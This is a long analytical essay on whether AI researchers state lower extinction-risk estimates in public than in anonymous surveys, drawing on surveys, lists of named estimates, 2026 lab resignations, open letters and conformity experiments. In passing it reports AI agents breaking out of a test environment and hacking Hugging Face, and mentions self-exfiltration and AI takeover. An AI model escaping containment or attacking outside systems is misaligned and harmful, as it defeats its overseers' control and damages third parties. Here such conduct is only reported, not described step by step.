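Bensinger's 2021 survey went to a much smaller and more worried population. He wrote to about 117 people who researched long-term questions about AI at MIRI, OpenAI, DeepMind, Open Philanthropy, Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI. Forty-four replied, a response rate of about 38% (*Existential risk from AI survey results*).

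He asked how likely it was that the overall value of the future would be drastically lower than it could have been, for either of two reasons. For the first, too little technical research on AI safety, the median was 20%. For the second, AI systems failing to do what the people deploying them intended, it was 30%. Respondents could choose whether to state an employer. The answers about AI systems failing to do what was intended differed considerably between those who did and those who didn't:

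| Employer stated | Respondents | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | 5 | 80% | 70% |
| Another organisation | 22 | 28% | 26% |
| None | 17 | 45% | 35% |

Respondents who withheld their employer gave a mean estimate 17 percentage points higher than those who named an employer other than MIRI. Researchers may lower their estimates when a reader could connect them to an employer, but the gap could also arise because some of those who withheld their employer worked at MIRI. Five or six such people, with the same mean estimate as the respondents who named MIRI, would account for the entire gap.

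The gap could also be due to chance. If answers within each group have a standard deviation of about 30 points, the gap is less than twice its standard error. Self-selection is another possible explanation, because respondents chose whether to name an employer. Someone with an estimate of 60% may have left the box blank to avoid embarrassing her organisation, but would have given the same estimate if she had filled it in. The gap would then show that people with high estimates are more reluctant to name their employer, even if none of them changed an answer.

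This evidence is weak, but it is the closest any of these surveys comes to comparing more and less identifiable answers. None of them randomly assigned people to answer anonymously or by name, and no published survey of AI researchers seems to have done so.

Another survey of the same community, by Carlier, Clarke and Schuett, found lower medians than Bensinger's did, even though it used a broader definition of catastrophe, which should produce higher numbers. Its 75 respondents gave a median of 10% and a mean of 23% for an existential catastrophe due to AI at any time, and a median of 5% for one within fifty years. Unlike Bensinger's, its definition included deliberate misuse, cases in which AI merely contributed to the disaster, and cases in which humanity survived but used AI badly enough to fall permanently short of its potential.

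The two surveys' results differ partly because different people took part. In Bensinger's survey, 5 of the 27 people who stated an employer worked at MIRI, compared with 1 of 43 in Carlier and colleagues' survey. But removing those five lowers Bensinger's mean only from 40% to 35%. Carlier and colleagues also invited more people from small policy and research groups, left out OpenAI and DeepMind, and looked for people who had taken time to form their own view of the risk. Bensinger's respondents knew that he thought the risk was high.

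The answer scale may also have mattered. Bensinger let people write any probability, while Carlier and colleagues had them pick the closest of 33 values, starting at 0.0001%. Fourteen of the values were below 10% and only two were above 90%. Bensinger pointed out that such a list makes low answers look normal. He had to scroll down three pages to find 65%, though he doubted that the order alone had much effect. Respondents with no firm estimate may assume that the designers put ordinary opinions near the middle of the list, where the value is 20%. But having many low values to choose from helps anyone who believes 0.01% and might otherwise round it up to 1%. Because the survey didn't give a random half of its respondents a blank box instead, nobody can say how much of the gap between 10% and 30% comes from the scale.

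A participant in the forum discussion remembered feeling uneasy about answering a 2020 survey, apparently this one. They were about to enter 65% for questions on which they expected many reputable colleagues to say 10%, and worried about making themselves or their community look weird. They believed the survey was anonymised, and they gave their real estimates despite the worry. Anonymity protects individuals, but respondents who care about their group's reputation can still feel pressure, because the published average will reflect on the whole group.

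The most recent figures from this community are from February 2026. Before that year's Summit on Existential Security, attendees (leaders and prominent thinkers in AI safety and related fields) estimated the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. Among the 59 respondents who agreed to have their answers shared publicly, the median was 25% and the mean was 34%.

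That condition adds a second selection effect to the one created by the guest list. Suppose 20 more people had answered and refused publication. If all 20 were above the published median, the true median could be as high as the 40th of the 59 published answers in ascending order. If all 20 were below it, the true median could be as low as the 20th. The answers are probably widely spread, so those two values could be far apart. People might refuse because their number is embarrassingly high, or embarrassingly low for a leader in the field, or because they expect to be recognised in so small a group. The rise from 10% to 25% since the survey by Carlier and colleagues is not good evidence of a trend, since the summit drew a different group and asked about a different outcome.

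### Questions that do not ask for a probability

A survey can avoid prompting respondents to think of extinction by not mentioning it. O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers, asked them an open question about their concerns, and coded the thousands of written answers by hand. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that only 3% were most worried about existential risk, which was not among the top ten concerns. The article presents this finding as a corrective to media hype.

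It is reasonable evidence against the idea that AI researchers think mainly about extinction, but it doesn't contradict ESPAI's median of 5%. A researcher can put the chance of extinction at 5% and still name misinformation as her main worry, because misinformation is already happening and she may know what to do about it. If every respondent did this, nobody would name extinction in answer to the open question, and ESPAI's median would still be 5%.

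Open and closed questions probably also create different social pressures. By asking for the probability of extinction, a survey's organisers signal that the subject is respectable, so respondents need no courage to write 5%. A respondent who raises extinction unprompted has to choose it over concerns that her colleagues may regard as more serious. An open question may therefore understate private worry in a department where talk of extinction sounds cranky, while a closed question may overstate it by suggesting the idea. Coding the open answers adds some uncertainty, because a worry about "losing control" could fit several categories.

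The UCL survey is also more susceptible to non-response bias. AI Impacts, which has an interest in the comparison, notes that the UCL survey was 53% larger than ESPAI 2023 but had a response rate of 4%. According to AI Impacts, the UCL team used an opaque method to choose the population, reported no efforts to reduce or measure non-response bias, and apparently excluded about 20% of completed surveys.

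In Severin Field's 2025 survey of 111 AI experts, 78% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the argument that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek the same things, such as resources and protection from being switched off. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with such ideas. Low estimates in a broad survey may therefore come from people who have not met the arguments, rather than from people who understate their estimates. They may equally come from people who have seen enough of the arguments to lose interest. The 78% is harder to interpret, because agreeing that one's profession should be concerned about catastrophe is close to agreeing that it should be responsible. Few people would want to be seen to disagree, and a respondent who privately puts the risk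 at 0.1% can sincerely agree.

*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reported on a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI. Sandle took this as a sign that unease about the pace of development has spread beyond a small group of safety campaigners. But the result can't be converted into a probability of AI catastrophe. A researcher who puts extinction at 2% may want a slowdown because she finds that risk intolerable or is worried about jobs, while another who puts it at 30% may oppose one because she expects less careful developers to take the lead.

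## Comparing public figures' numbers with anonymous surveys

If people who work on AI understate their fears in public, estimates with names attached should be lower than estimates without. The best-known figures of each kind point the other way. Grey and Segerie list estimates from twelve named people:

| Person | Role | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Roman Yampolskiy | Computer scientist working on AI safety | 99.9% |
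| Eliezer Yudkowsky | Founder of MIRI | Over 95% |
| Dan Hendrycks | Director of the Center for AI Safety | Over 80% |
| Holden Karnofsky | Co-founder of Open Philanthropy | 50% |
| Paul Christiano | Alignment researcher | 46% |
| Yoshua Bengio | Computer scientist and Turing Award winner | 20% |
| Elon Musk | Head of Tesla and SpaceX | 10–30% |
| Dario Amodei | Chief executive of Anthropic | 10–25% |
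| Geoffrey Hinton | Computer scientist and Nobel laureate | 10–20% |
| Vitalik Buterin | Co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum | 10% |
| Yann LeCun | Computer scientist, formerly at Meta | Under 0.01% |
| Marc Andreessen | Venture capitalist | 0% |

The median of the public figures' estimates is 20%, using the midpoint of each range and counting "over 80%" as 80%. The median in the 2023 round of ESPAI was 5%. The means are 38% for the public figures and 16% for ESPAI. Using the bottom of every range lowers the public figures' median to 15%, and using the top raises it to 27.5%. The median is also 20% in a wider count of 37 public figures with a number on record, including two technology journalists and a live-streamer.

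The typical named person's estimate, 20%, is four times the typical survey answer. This is some evidence against the view that publicity pushes estimates down, though its strength depends on which estimates the 20% figure is based on.

### What the lists record

Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) supports some of the twelve figures, giving 99.99% for Yampolskiy and about 20% for Musk. Others are loose versions of what the person said. PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to AI development, explains LeCun's tiny figure in its *List of p(doom) values* with the words "less likely than an asteroid". Axios quotes him calling doom "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust", which allows a much higher probability. Someone could sincerely say that while believing the probability was 0.1%.

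Karnofsky's 50% is harder to trace to a belief. In a 2022 essay, he wrote that he had little sympathy for anyone who, assuming transformative AI arrived very soon, put the odds of an AI takeover below 10% or above 90%. The midpoint of that range is 50%, but he declined to name a single number, and the odds were conditional on that early arrival.

Christiano's 46% comes from a 2023 post in which he estimated the chance that humanity would irreversibly mess up its future within ten years of building powerful AI. In the same post, he put the chance of an AI takeover at only about 20%. His recent statements contain no figure that could update the list. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, quotes him on a "meaningful risk" of catastrophic loss of control in the very near term. Axios quotes his expectation that humanity will permanently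 lose control of superintelligence if it is built without more robust alignment, but this prediction is conditional and doesn't give the overall probability of losing control.

Buterin had moved to 12% by August 2025, and Amodei's latest figure is 25%. Using both of these figures, entering 20% for Christiano and dropping Karnofsky leaves the median at 20%. These corrections affect what the median means more than they affect its size.

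The choice of which Hinton estimate to use matters much more. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, from If Anyone Builds It, quotes him putting the risk at more than 50%, his personal estimate before allowing for other people's views. Replacing his 15% with 50% raises the median of the original list from 20% to 33%. Whoever compiles a list chooses which statements to use as well as which people to include, so a compiler who wants to alarm or reassure readers can do so without misquoting anyone.

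Figures also change as writers repeat them. 董, in *AI真的会毁灭人类吗？* ("Will AI really destroy humanity?"), reports that a BBC interviewer asked Hinton whether the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years was above 10%, and that he replied that 10% was not "unreasonable". But the summary at the top of the article states that he believes the chance is over 10%. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, first quotes Hubinger's estimate for "the next decade" correctly, then restates it as an estimate for 2030, which shortens the period by about six years.

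People who won't give a number tend to drop out of the calculation. Shendruk lists Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, at "greater than 0%", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has said much the same. Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, gave 10–90% in 2023. Using the midpoint would turn that range into 50%, a precise estimate that he had avoided making. The reputational models predict this kind of vagueness from named speakers, and converting every answer to a single percentage hides it.

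Some compilers of p(doom) estimates warn readers about comparing them directly. Simon Fraser University's *Published p(doom) estimates, grouped by epistemic position* also sorts people by whether they think external controls can contain AI and flags conflicts of interest.

### Splitting the gap into four parts

The difference between 20% and 5% combines a reporting effect with differences in wording, date and people. To see how they add up, imagine closing the gap in steps. First, put the same questions to the twelve on the same day without attaching their names, and call the resulting fall in the median R, for reporting. Next, replace their various questions with ESPAI's (W, for wording). Move the exercise to autumn 2023, when AI Impacts ran that round (D, for date). Finally, swap the twelve for ESPAI's respondents (S, for selection). By construction,

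R + W + D + S = 15 percentage points.

Taking the steps in a different order could change the size of each part but not the total. Nobody has observed the medians in between, so we know only that the four parts add up to 15 points. If the twelve exaggerate in public, R is positive. If they understate by ten points, R is −10 and the other three parts add up to 25. The gap is evidence against understatement only to the extent that W, D and S can't plausibly add up to more than 15.

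Two surveys that published no names beside the answers produced medians 20 points apart, which is more than the gap between the twelve public figures and ESPAI. Shendruk reports that in a 2022 Forecasting Research Institute exercise with 169 experts, the highest median for any group was 4.75%, from general experts on existential risk who were asked about AI causing human extinction by 2100. The leaders who answered before the February 2026 Summit on Existential Security had a median of 25% for extinction or permanent disempowerment by the same year. Both groups work on existential risk professionally.

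Wording accounts for some of this. PauseAI notes that in the same Forecasting Research Institute study, domain experts put existential risk from AI at 3% and an AI catastrophe, which has a lower threshold, at 12%. Christiano's two figures differ for the same reason. Bengio's 20% was for a "catastrophic" outcome, which could include disasters that ESPAI's question leaves out. He based it partly on a 50% chance that AI would reach human-level capabilities within a decade and a better-than-even chance that the AI, or people using it, would then act against humanity at scale. On balance, W is probably positive, although a few public estimates, such as Hubinger's, are for something narrower than ESPAI's question.

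The entries on the list date from 2022 to 2025, while the ESPAI answers date from a few weeks in 2023. One person's estimate can change by four times the whole gap within two years. Hendrycks said in December 2023 that his was over 80%, up from about 20% two years earlier. D could be positive or negative, since some people have presumably become less worried.

### Selection with no misreporting

Selection alone could produce the entire gap. In a hypothetical field of 10,000 researchers who all report exactly what they believe, 9,000 put the risk at 5% and 1,000 put it at 40%. If 1% of the first group and 20% of the second speak publicly, the public hears from 90 researchers who say 5% and 200 who say 40%. The higher estimate then makes up 69% of public estimates, so the public median is 40%, although the median in the field is 5%.

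If the speaking rates are reversed, 1,800 people from the majority and ten from the worried minority speak publicly, so only about one public estimate in 180 is high. The public median is now 5%, the same as the true median, but the public mean is 5.2% when the true mean is 8.5%. An outsider would conclude that almost nobody in the field is very worried, although one researcher in ten is.

What matters is the ratio of the two speaking rates. If a share h of the field holds the high view, and those people are k times as likely to speak as the rest, then

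odds that a public voice holds the high view = k × h / (1 − h).

With h at 10% the worried minority becomes a majority of the public voices as soon as k passes 9.

Selection can also occur alongside heavy understatement. If all 200 worried speakers in the first case were embarrassed by their belief and said 25% when they meant 40%, the public median would fall to 25%, which is still five times the median in the field. A comparison with an anonymous survey would then suggest that public figures exaggerate, even though every one of these speakers understates by 15 points.

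We don't know how much the real speaking rates differ, but there are reasons they might. Someone who believes 40% has a reason to warn people, while someone who believes 0.1% may find the topic tedious. Reporters looking for warnings also call people who give them. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) gathers nine experts because they warn that AI could kill everyone. On the list of twelve, Yampolskiy, Yudkowsky, Hendrycks, Christiano and Karnofsky were known for working on AI risk or funding that work. The other seven have a median of 15%, so leaving out the specialists narrows the gap by a third. It doesn't remove selection, because most people in the positions those seven used to hold have never announced a number.

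The choice of survey matters just as much. The twelve public figures' estimates are 15 points higher than those in ESPAI and 10 points higher than those in the 2020 survey of AI safety and governance researchers by Carlier and colleagues. They are level with those in Bensinger's 2021 survey or 10 points lower, depending on which of its two questions one uses. Someone could therefore cite ESPAI to argue that public figures exaggerate, or Bensinger's survey to argue that they hold back.

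### The 2021 dispute over a database

Bensinger's results started an argument on the Effective Altruism Forum about this kind of comparison. One participant, who kept a database of published estimates of existential risk, ranked the new survey's estimate roughly fourth highest among about fifteen. Twelve of the other entries came from named authors, and nine of those were lower than the survey's, including Carlsmith's and the philosopher Toby Ord's. This surprised the participant, who had predicted a lower result. Most of the published estimates came from people at the same organisations that Bensinger had surveyed, and the average of 44 people ought to be nearer the middle than any one person's estimate.

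Another participant blamed social pressure, which could have silenced people with high estimates or lowered the numbers they gave.

The keeper replied that anonymised surveys should then generally give high estimates, but they had not. Three earlier ones had produced notably lower figures than Bensinger's: a poll at a 2008 conference on global catastrophic risks and surveys by Grace and colleagues and by Carlier and colleagues. A defender of the social-pressure theory could attribute the differences between surveys to noise, but to the keeper this looked like an ad hoc fix to save the theory.

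The defender answered that only the 2020 survey was a fair test, because the 2008 poll was too old and Grace and colleagues had asked machine-learning researchers, who approach the subject differently. The 2020 survey had also reached people with less expertise, who may defer to the apparent expert consensus. If experts understate their probabilities in public, that consensus will look lower than it is, and people who defer to it will repeat the lower number even anonymously. Comparing public and anonymous answers could then underestimate the reporting effect, because public pressure would have lowered both.

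The keeper was right that the social-pressure theory had not made a successful prediction. But the three low surveys were low compared with Bensinger's survey. They would count directly against the theory only if their estimates were no higher than the ones the same populations gave under their own names for the same event, and nobody had those named estimates.

The defender had even less to go on. Suppose survey results are scattered just as widely as the individual estimates in the database, with no effect of anonymity at all. The chance that at least one of four surveys ranks in the top four of fifteen is then

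1 − (11/15)⁴ ≈ 71%.

One high survey in four would be unremarkable. Survey averages should vary less than individual estimates, so the true chance of a high survey is probably lower, but the wording also favoured a high result. Bensinger's questions were broad and had no deadline, whereas Carlsmith's estimate had a deadline and Christiano's entry covered only one type of alignment failure. It would be hard to support more from the data than the keeper's tentative conclusion that noise, some effect of publicity and the respondents' knowledge of Bensinger's own views had each contributed a little.

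In 2021 the attributed estimates in this database were mostly lower than those in Bensinger's survey, but in the later comparison, which used Grey and Segerie's list, the attributed estimates were higher, so the apparent effect of publicity reversed. People's candour may not have changed, because the two comparisons used different sets of named people, survey respondents and questions. Christiano's estimate was below Bensinger's survey in the first collection and 46% in the second, but the two estimates were for different events.

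### The same person, asked twice

If one person answers the same question twice in the same week, once for publication and once in confidence, differences in selection, wording and date can't explain a gap between the answers. Her beliefs about AI affect both answers equally, so subtracting one from the other leaves only the reporting effect and random variation. Randomly assigning half of a group to answer publicly and the other half to answer in confidence achieves the same thing on average.

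The estimates could vary considerably by chance. Shendruk calls p(doom) a hunch with a percent sign and argues that combining many baseless numbers only produces another baseless number. According to Axios, Hinton told CNN that anybody who gives such a probability is "really just making a wild guess". If they are right, the figures reveal little about AI, but they could still show how people respond to an audience. If someone's guess drops from 20% to 10% whenever a reporter is listening, the audience is affecting what that person reports. But researchers would need enough pairs of estimates to distinguish such a drop from random variation.

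Asking each person for both a public and an anonymous answer takes fewer participants than comparing separate groups. If the difference between a person's two answers varies by chance with a standard deviation of 10 points, about 32 people are enough for an 80% chance of detecting an average shift of five points. Separate groups need more people because answers vary much more from person to person. The answers from the 2026 summit had a standard deviation of 24 points, and with that much spread, the same test needs about 360 people in each group.

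Yet no one seems to have published even one pair of numerical answers from the same person to the same question about AI catastrophe, one given in confidence and one for attribution. Coxon's remark that executives soften their wording for the press, which Zeteo reproduces, does concern the same people speaking to two audiences, but he gave no names or numbers. Hinton stated both of his figures publicly. The forum participant who noticed giving low numbers to sceptical listeners was recalling conversations about when transformative AI would arrive. Someone else in the 2021 discussion volunteered that their own answer to Bensinger's first question was 20%, but they were repeating their private answer, so the two were bound to match.

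Pairing a person's private and attributed answers requires someone to know that both came from them. Because the attributed answer carries a name, the private one can be confidential but not strictly anonymous. A respondent who distrusts the researchers may shade both answers equally, and the pair will then show no difference. Measuring the effect of full anonymity requires randomly assigning half the respondents to answer anonymously and the other half to answer by name.

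Existing records may still make it possible to pair some people's confidential answers with their public estimates. Bensinger removed respondents' names from the spreadsheet he released, so he once had them, and some of his 44 respondents had probably published estimates. If their consent allowed it, he could match their survey answers to those estimates and report only the average difference. The published estimates would mostly be for other events and deadlines, so the match would be rough, and a few people could easily dominate the average.

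## Case reports: AI company staff speaking under their own names

Coxon wrote that senior colleagues sound calmer in the press than in private, but he gave no names or numbers. Several colleagues then replied under their own names, and a few people gave a figure.

### Three weeks in September

Coxon was 27 and had spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic when he posted his resignation on 8 September 2026. He wrote that the catastrophe AI's builders feared could come by the end of the decade. According to Nolan, he also said that staff at OpenAI had "not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while those at Anthropic understood them. But Mills (2026) reports in *Scoop* that Coxon had been at Anthropic for only four months. If the frightened executives were Anthropic's, he had little time to compare what they said in private with what they told reporters.

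Hubinger answered the post 83 minutes after it appeared, giving a figure of more than 10% within a decade. City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* reports his caveat that the risk from current models is low and that he worries about superintelligence arising when AI systems help to build their successors. Marks wrote that AI could cause extinction "or similarly bad outcomes", possibly within a few years, and that more senior employees are generally more concerned. If he and Coxon are both right, the gap between private and public language is widest among senior employees, whom reporters most want to quote. Joe Benton, another Anthropic researcher, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate".

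Most of those who followed gave no number. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI wrote that he didn't know his probabilities for literal extinction but called the pace of development terrifying. Anna Wang, who had moved from Google DeepMind to Anthropic, said Coxon's view was common among her peers. On 13 September Amodei told CNN that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him", a remark the blogger paddo (2026) recorded in *I Agree With Jacob*.

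At the end of the month, the non-profit Palisade Research released video testimonials from current and former staff of OpenAI and DeepMind. In one, according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*, DeepMind researcher Neel Nanda put the chance that AI could lead to human extinction at 10% or more. Juan Felipe Ceron Uribe, an alignment engineer at OpenAI, said it was "anybody's guess" whether the result would be a cure for cancer, mass unemployment or everyone's death.

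Hubinger and Nanda both gave lower bounds, as Karnofsky did in 2016, so their estimates could be much higher. Giving a probability for only one outcome can conceal just as much. In AI Impacts' *Interview on the strength of the evidence for AI risk claims*, an unnamed researcher on the alignment team of a major lab gives a 25% chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 and an 85% chance that it permanently disempowers humanity by then. That researcher could truthfully post "more than 10%" for extinction, and readers would not learn about the 85% estimate for disempowerment.

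The interview also gives the researcher only weak anonymity. AI Impacts describes the researcher as an associate professor of computer science who works on a major lab's alignment team. Few people fit that description, so a colleague might well guess who it is.

### Who was moved to reply

Nobody had polled these people anonymously before September, so there is no earlier anonymous figure to compare with their public statements. The people who replied were also self-selected. In a public online debate in 2025 about whether safety researchers should speak out, one OpenAI employee wrote that there was only a tiny chance of superintelligent AI killing or disempowering humanity in the next few decades. The same employee felt good about speeding up OpenAI's work. Someone with that view had little reason to answer Coxon, and would have looked callous if they had.

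The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called the September replies a "preference cascade", in which people who had hidden a belief admitted to it after seeing others do so. Lichtenberg raises the possibility of an "availability cascade", Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's term for a process in which people come to find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it, whether or not it is true. This can make agreement look much wider than it is. Researchers' beliefs may also have changed because the technology had. In July, OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face, and a researcher who said 10% in September might sincerely have said 5% in June.

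### What the same people had said before

Most of the main speakers had already voiced concern publicly, which makes the preference cascade less convincing. Amodei gave his 25% estimate in September 2025. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called for "extreme caution" after Coxon's posts, but two days before them he had written in a blog post that the race towards self-improving AI was risky and that he favoured both voluntary steps and binding rules to slow it down. In the 2025 debate, one participant cited Hubinger as proof that someone could say such things publicly and keep working at Anthropic. An employee who worked on Anthropic's models also argued publicly in that debate that halting AI progress for decades would be better than the present course.

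Even earlier, in May 2023, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Coxon himself pointed to this when Mills interviewed him, saying that serious leaders in the industry had already acknowledged the potential for human extinction. Their belief that extinction was possible was therefore already public, and his account added how frightened they sound in private.

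The audience had changed more than these speakers had. About 6 million people saw Jan Leike's post when he left OpenAI in May 2024, complaining that safety had lost out to "shiny products". Mrinank Sharma's warning on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 reached about a million people. Coxon's first post had 169 million views by 13 September. Most of those readers had not seen a lab employee say "AI could kill all humans" before, and Zeteo described the people who replied as if they had been keeping this view to themselves. That may be true of less prominent staff such as Wolfe and Wang, but nobody seems to have collected what they said earlier.

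### Marketing before a share offering

Critics had already attributed AI companies' warnings to commercial motives before Coxon resigned. The Star's *OpenAI, Anthropic warn of AI dangers* (2026) reported several such criticisms in June, just after Anthropic and OpenAI announced preliminary filings for share offerings. David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's top AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "fear-mongering" to obtain regulation that would sideline its competitors. LeCun had made much the same argument. The academic Gary Marcus thought both companies' talk of slowing down sounded like "pre-IPO marketing" aimed at a public that was turning against AI.

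Coxon answered that he had nothing to gain from raising Anthropic's valuation, because he had left two months before any of his shares vested (became his to keep). This is a good answer about Anthropic. He still holds equity in OpenAI, but accusing the company of gambling with people's lives seems unlikely to promote it.

His answer doesn't cover colleagues who stayed. Drake Thomas, a member of Anthropic's technical staff, wrote that he would give up his equity for a 1% better chance of survival, and that he and his colleagues were simply scared. Zeteo asked in reply whether they would still do so once the offering brought in billions. No one can offer Thomas that trade, so he loses nothing by saying he would make it, though he may still be sincere.

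The content of the posts is better evidence than the protestations. Hubinger wrote that Anthropic had no plan for aligning superintelligence and wasn't clearly on track to get one. A marketing department might want investors to hear that the product is powerful, but it would be unlikely to add that the company doesn't know how to control what comes next. In its official statement that week, Anthropic instead said it had some of the strongest safeguards in the industry. US securities law also restricts what a company may say to increase demand for its shares before a listing, so Anthropic's lawyers had reason to prefer silence.

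Critics found that The Wall Street Journal had published an exclusive quoting Coxon 18 minutes before his thread appeared. As paddo concludes, he had evidently arranged the publicity in advance, but people also arrange publicity for sincere warnings. The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it* reports that a top Pentagon official dismissed the warning as a "doom loop", so it did not please every powerful audience.

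A weaker version of the marketing theory is harder to rule out. If Anthropic tolerates frightening statements more than its competitors do, the public will hear more from its frightened employees, and its reputation for taking the risk seriously will benefit. This could happen even if Anthropic asked no one to post and every employee meant what they said.

Later in September, Reuters reported that Anthropic planned to warn prospective investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Investors can sue a company whose prospectus leaves out a material risk, which gives it a reason to disclose risks that it doesn't have in an interview. But the same threat leads lawyers to list remote dangers as well as likely ones, and the warning doesn't have to include a probability, so it should not be read as management's p(doom).

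### Two open letters

Open letters offer a different kind of evidence, since everyone signs the same text and some letters let people withhold their names. In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that the risks ran as far as human extinction, and asked companies to stop enforcing agreements that forbid criticism over such risks, to set up an anonymous channel for raising concerns, and not to retaliate against people who go public when other channels fail. Seven signed by name and six did not:

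| Signatories | Named | Unnamed |
|---|---|---|
| Current OpenAI staff | 0 | 4 |
| Former OpenAI staff | 5 | 2 |
| Current Google DeepMind staff | 1 | 0 |
| Former Google DeepMind staff | 1 | 0 |

All four signatories still working at OpenAI withheld their names, while five of the seven who had left gave theirs. If the six unnamed signatures had been randomly distributed among the eleven OpenAI signatories, the chance of all four current employees being unnamed would have been about 1 in 22. Thirteen self-selected people are weak evidence, but the letter is still better evidence about the effect of naming people than anything from September 2026, because everyone signed the same wording on the same date. It suggests that being employed made people reluctant to be identified with the warning. It doesn't show that anyone stated a lower probability, because signatories weren't asked for one.

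Nanda was the only current employee to sign by name, so he had already accepted this sort of exposure when he gave his 10% estimate two years later.

The July 2026 letter had far more signatories. In *AI researchers urge international safeguards*, Hsiao (2026) counted more than 1,100 employees and executives of leading AI companies calling for an international framework that could slow development if the risks outpaced human oversight. By 9 September the total had passed 1,300, so willingness to sign was widespread before Coxon posted anything. Lichtenberg and Nolan give totals and single out senior signatories, but neither says whether people could sign anonymously, so the total alone doesn't show how many employees no longer feared being identified with such a request. Several hundred unnamed signatories would show that many still did.

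Even if every name was public, the social pressure in 2026 differed from that in 2024. Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist had signed. A junior researcher who added her name was agreeing with her bosses, and at some companies refusing may have been more awkward than signing.

### How contracts and employers keep people quiet

The 2024 signatories had in mind the non-disparagement agreement that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign until that May. The agreement was a promise not to criticise the company, and OpenAI warned employees that they could lose equity they had already earned if they refused. After the terms became public, OpenAI said it would not enforce them. One signatory, Daniel Kokotajlo, had refused the agreement and expected to lose shares worth most of his family's wealth.

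Such a term can silence people without changing what they believe. Suppose two former employees each hold $2 million of equity and see a 25% chance of losing it if they speak, which is an expected cost of $500,000. Each would pay $10,000 to warn the public for every percentage point of risk she believes in. One believes the risk is 60% and speaks, because the warning is worth $600,000 to her, while the other believes it is 20% and keeps quiet, because hers is worth only $200,000. If the company then renounces the clause and the perceived chance of losing the shares falls to 5%, the expected cost drops to $100,000 and both speak. The average public estimate falls from 60% to 40%, although neither employee has changed her estimate. Such contracts may therefore make public estimates both rarer and more extreme.

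Non-disparagement terms also restrict criticism, such as "neither company is acting responsibly", more than a bare estimate, such as "I put the risk at 20%". A comparison of probabilities could therefore show no difference between bound and unbound employees even if the contract had kept bound employees from saying what they most wanted to say. But a cautious person who isn't sure what the terms prohibit may avoid the whole subject.

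The press office probably limits what current staff say more than their contracts do. In the 2025 debate, a DeepMind safety researcher said that, as they understood it, large companies let employees talk to journalists or appear on podcasts if they trust them not to produce a damaging headline. Press offices often insist on the right to edit a podcast, and an employee who embarrasses the company stops getting permission. The researcher tried to say only true things in interviews but avoided some subjects, and thought listeners should assume that anyone representing a large company is holding something back. Technical jargon also helps staff avoid damaging headlines, since "self-exfiltration" sounds duller than an AI escaping from its data centre.

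This account from someone who does the moderating supports Coxon's claim. It concerns omission and phrasing, not false numbers. The DeepMind researcher thought companies would object much less to a blunt post than to an unauthorised interview, which may explain why so many of the September statements appeared on X with a note that the author was writing in a personal capacity.

Speaking up can also harm a career more gradually. Staff in the Palisade videos said that AI labs celebrate people who build new models more than those who urge caution. The pressure probably varies between employers. The Anthropic employee who favoured a halt reported saying so regularly inside the company with little social penalty, and did not expect that to be true elsewhere. If so, some of the apparent difference in worry between Anthropic and its competitors reflects how comfortable their staff are voicing it.

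## Laboratory experiments on accountability and known audiences

The employees who spoke out in September 2026 chose whether to speak and to whom, so we can't use their statements to separate the effect of having an audience from the effect of what kind of person seeks one. Since the 1950s, psychologists have run laboratory experiments in which the experimenter chooses the audience, mostly with students and on questions much less serious than human extinction.

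### Answering in front of a group

In *Studies of Independence and Conformity*, Asch (1956) seated one male student at a time among seven to nine others who were working for him, and asked everyone to say aloud which of three lines was as long as a fourth. The student answered second to last. In 12 of the 18 rounds, the others all gave the same wrong answer. The 123 students tested this way were wrong 37% of the time in those rounds, although 29 of them never conformed. People who judged the lines alone were wrong less than 1% of the time.

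Asch then had 14 other students write their answers down while the group still answered aloud. These students were wrong 12.5% of the time, about a third as often as those who had answered aloud. When the group chose the worst of the three lines, students who erred aloud usually chose it too, while those who erred in writing always chose the less wrong line. Privacy therefore seems to have reduced how far students moved toward the group's answer as well as how often. The privacy was incomplete, though, because all but one of the 14 assumed that the experimenter would compare their answers with the group's.

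A year earlier, Deutsch and Gerard's *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment* had separated two reasons for following a group: wanting to meet others' expectations (normative influence) and taking others' answers as evidence (informational influence). Anonymity should weaken normative influence but not informational influence. Some of the 101 students did Asch's task face to face. Others sat behind partitions, answered by pressing a button, and saw lights that supposedly showed three other people's answers. Over 24 rigged rounds, students made an average of 7.1 errors face to face and 5.9 anonymously, about a sixth fewer. Many of the anonymous students didn't realise that the others couldn't identify their answers, so the true effect of anonymity is probably larger. But even with full anonymity, a student who sees three people agree has some reason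 to doubt his own eyes.

Two other changes had much larger effects. In one, Deutsch and Gerard promised theatre tickets to the five most accurate of twenty groups. Anonymous students then made 12.5 errors on average, more than twice as many as before, and nearly half of them mentioned feeling an obligation to the others. They conformed even though every error reduced their group's chance of winning. The forum participant who worried that an anonymous estimate of 65% would make a whole community look weird felt something similar.

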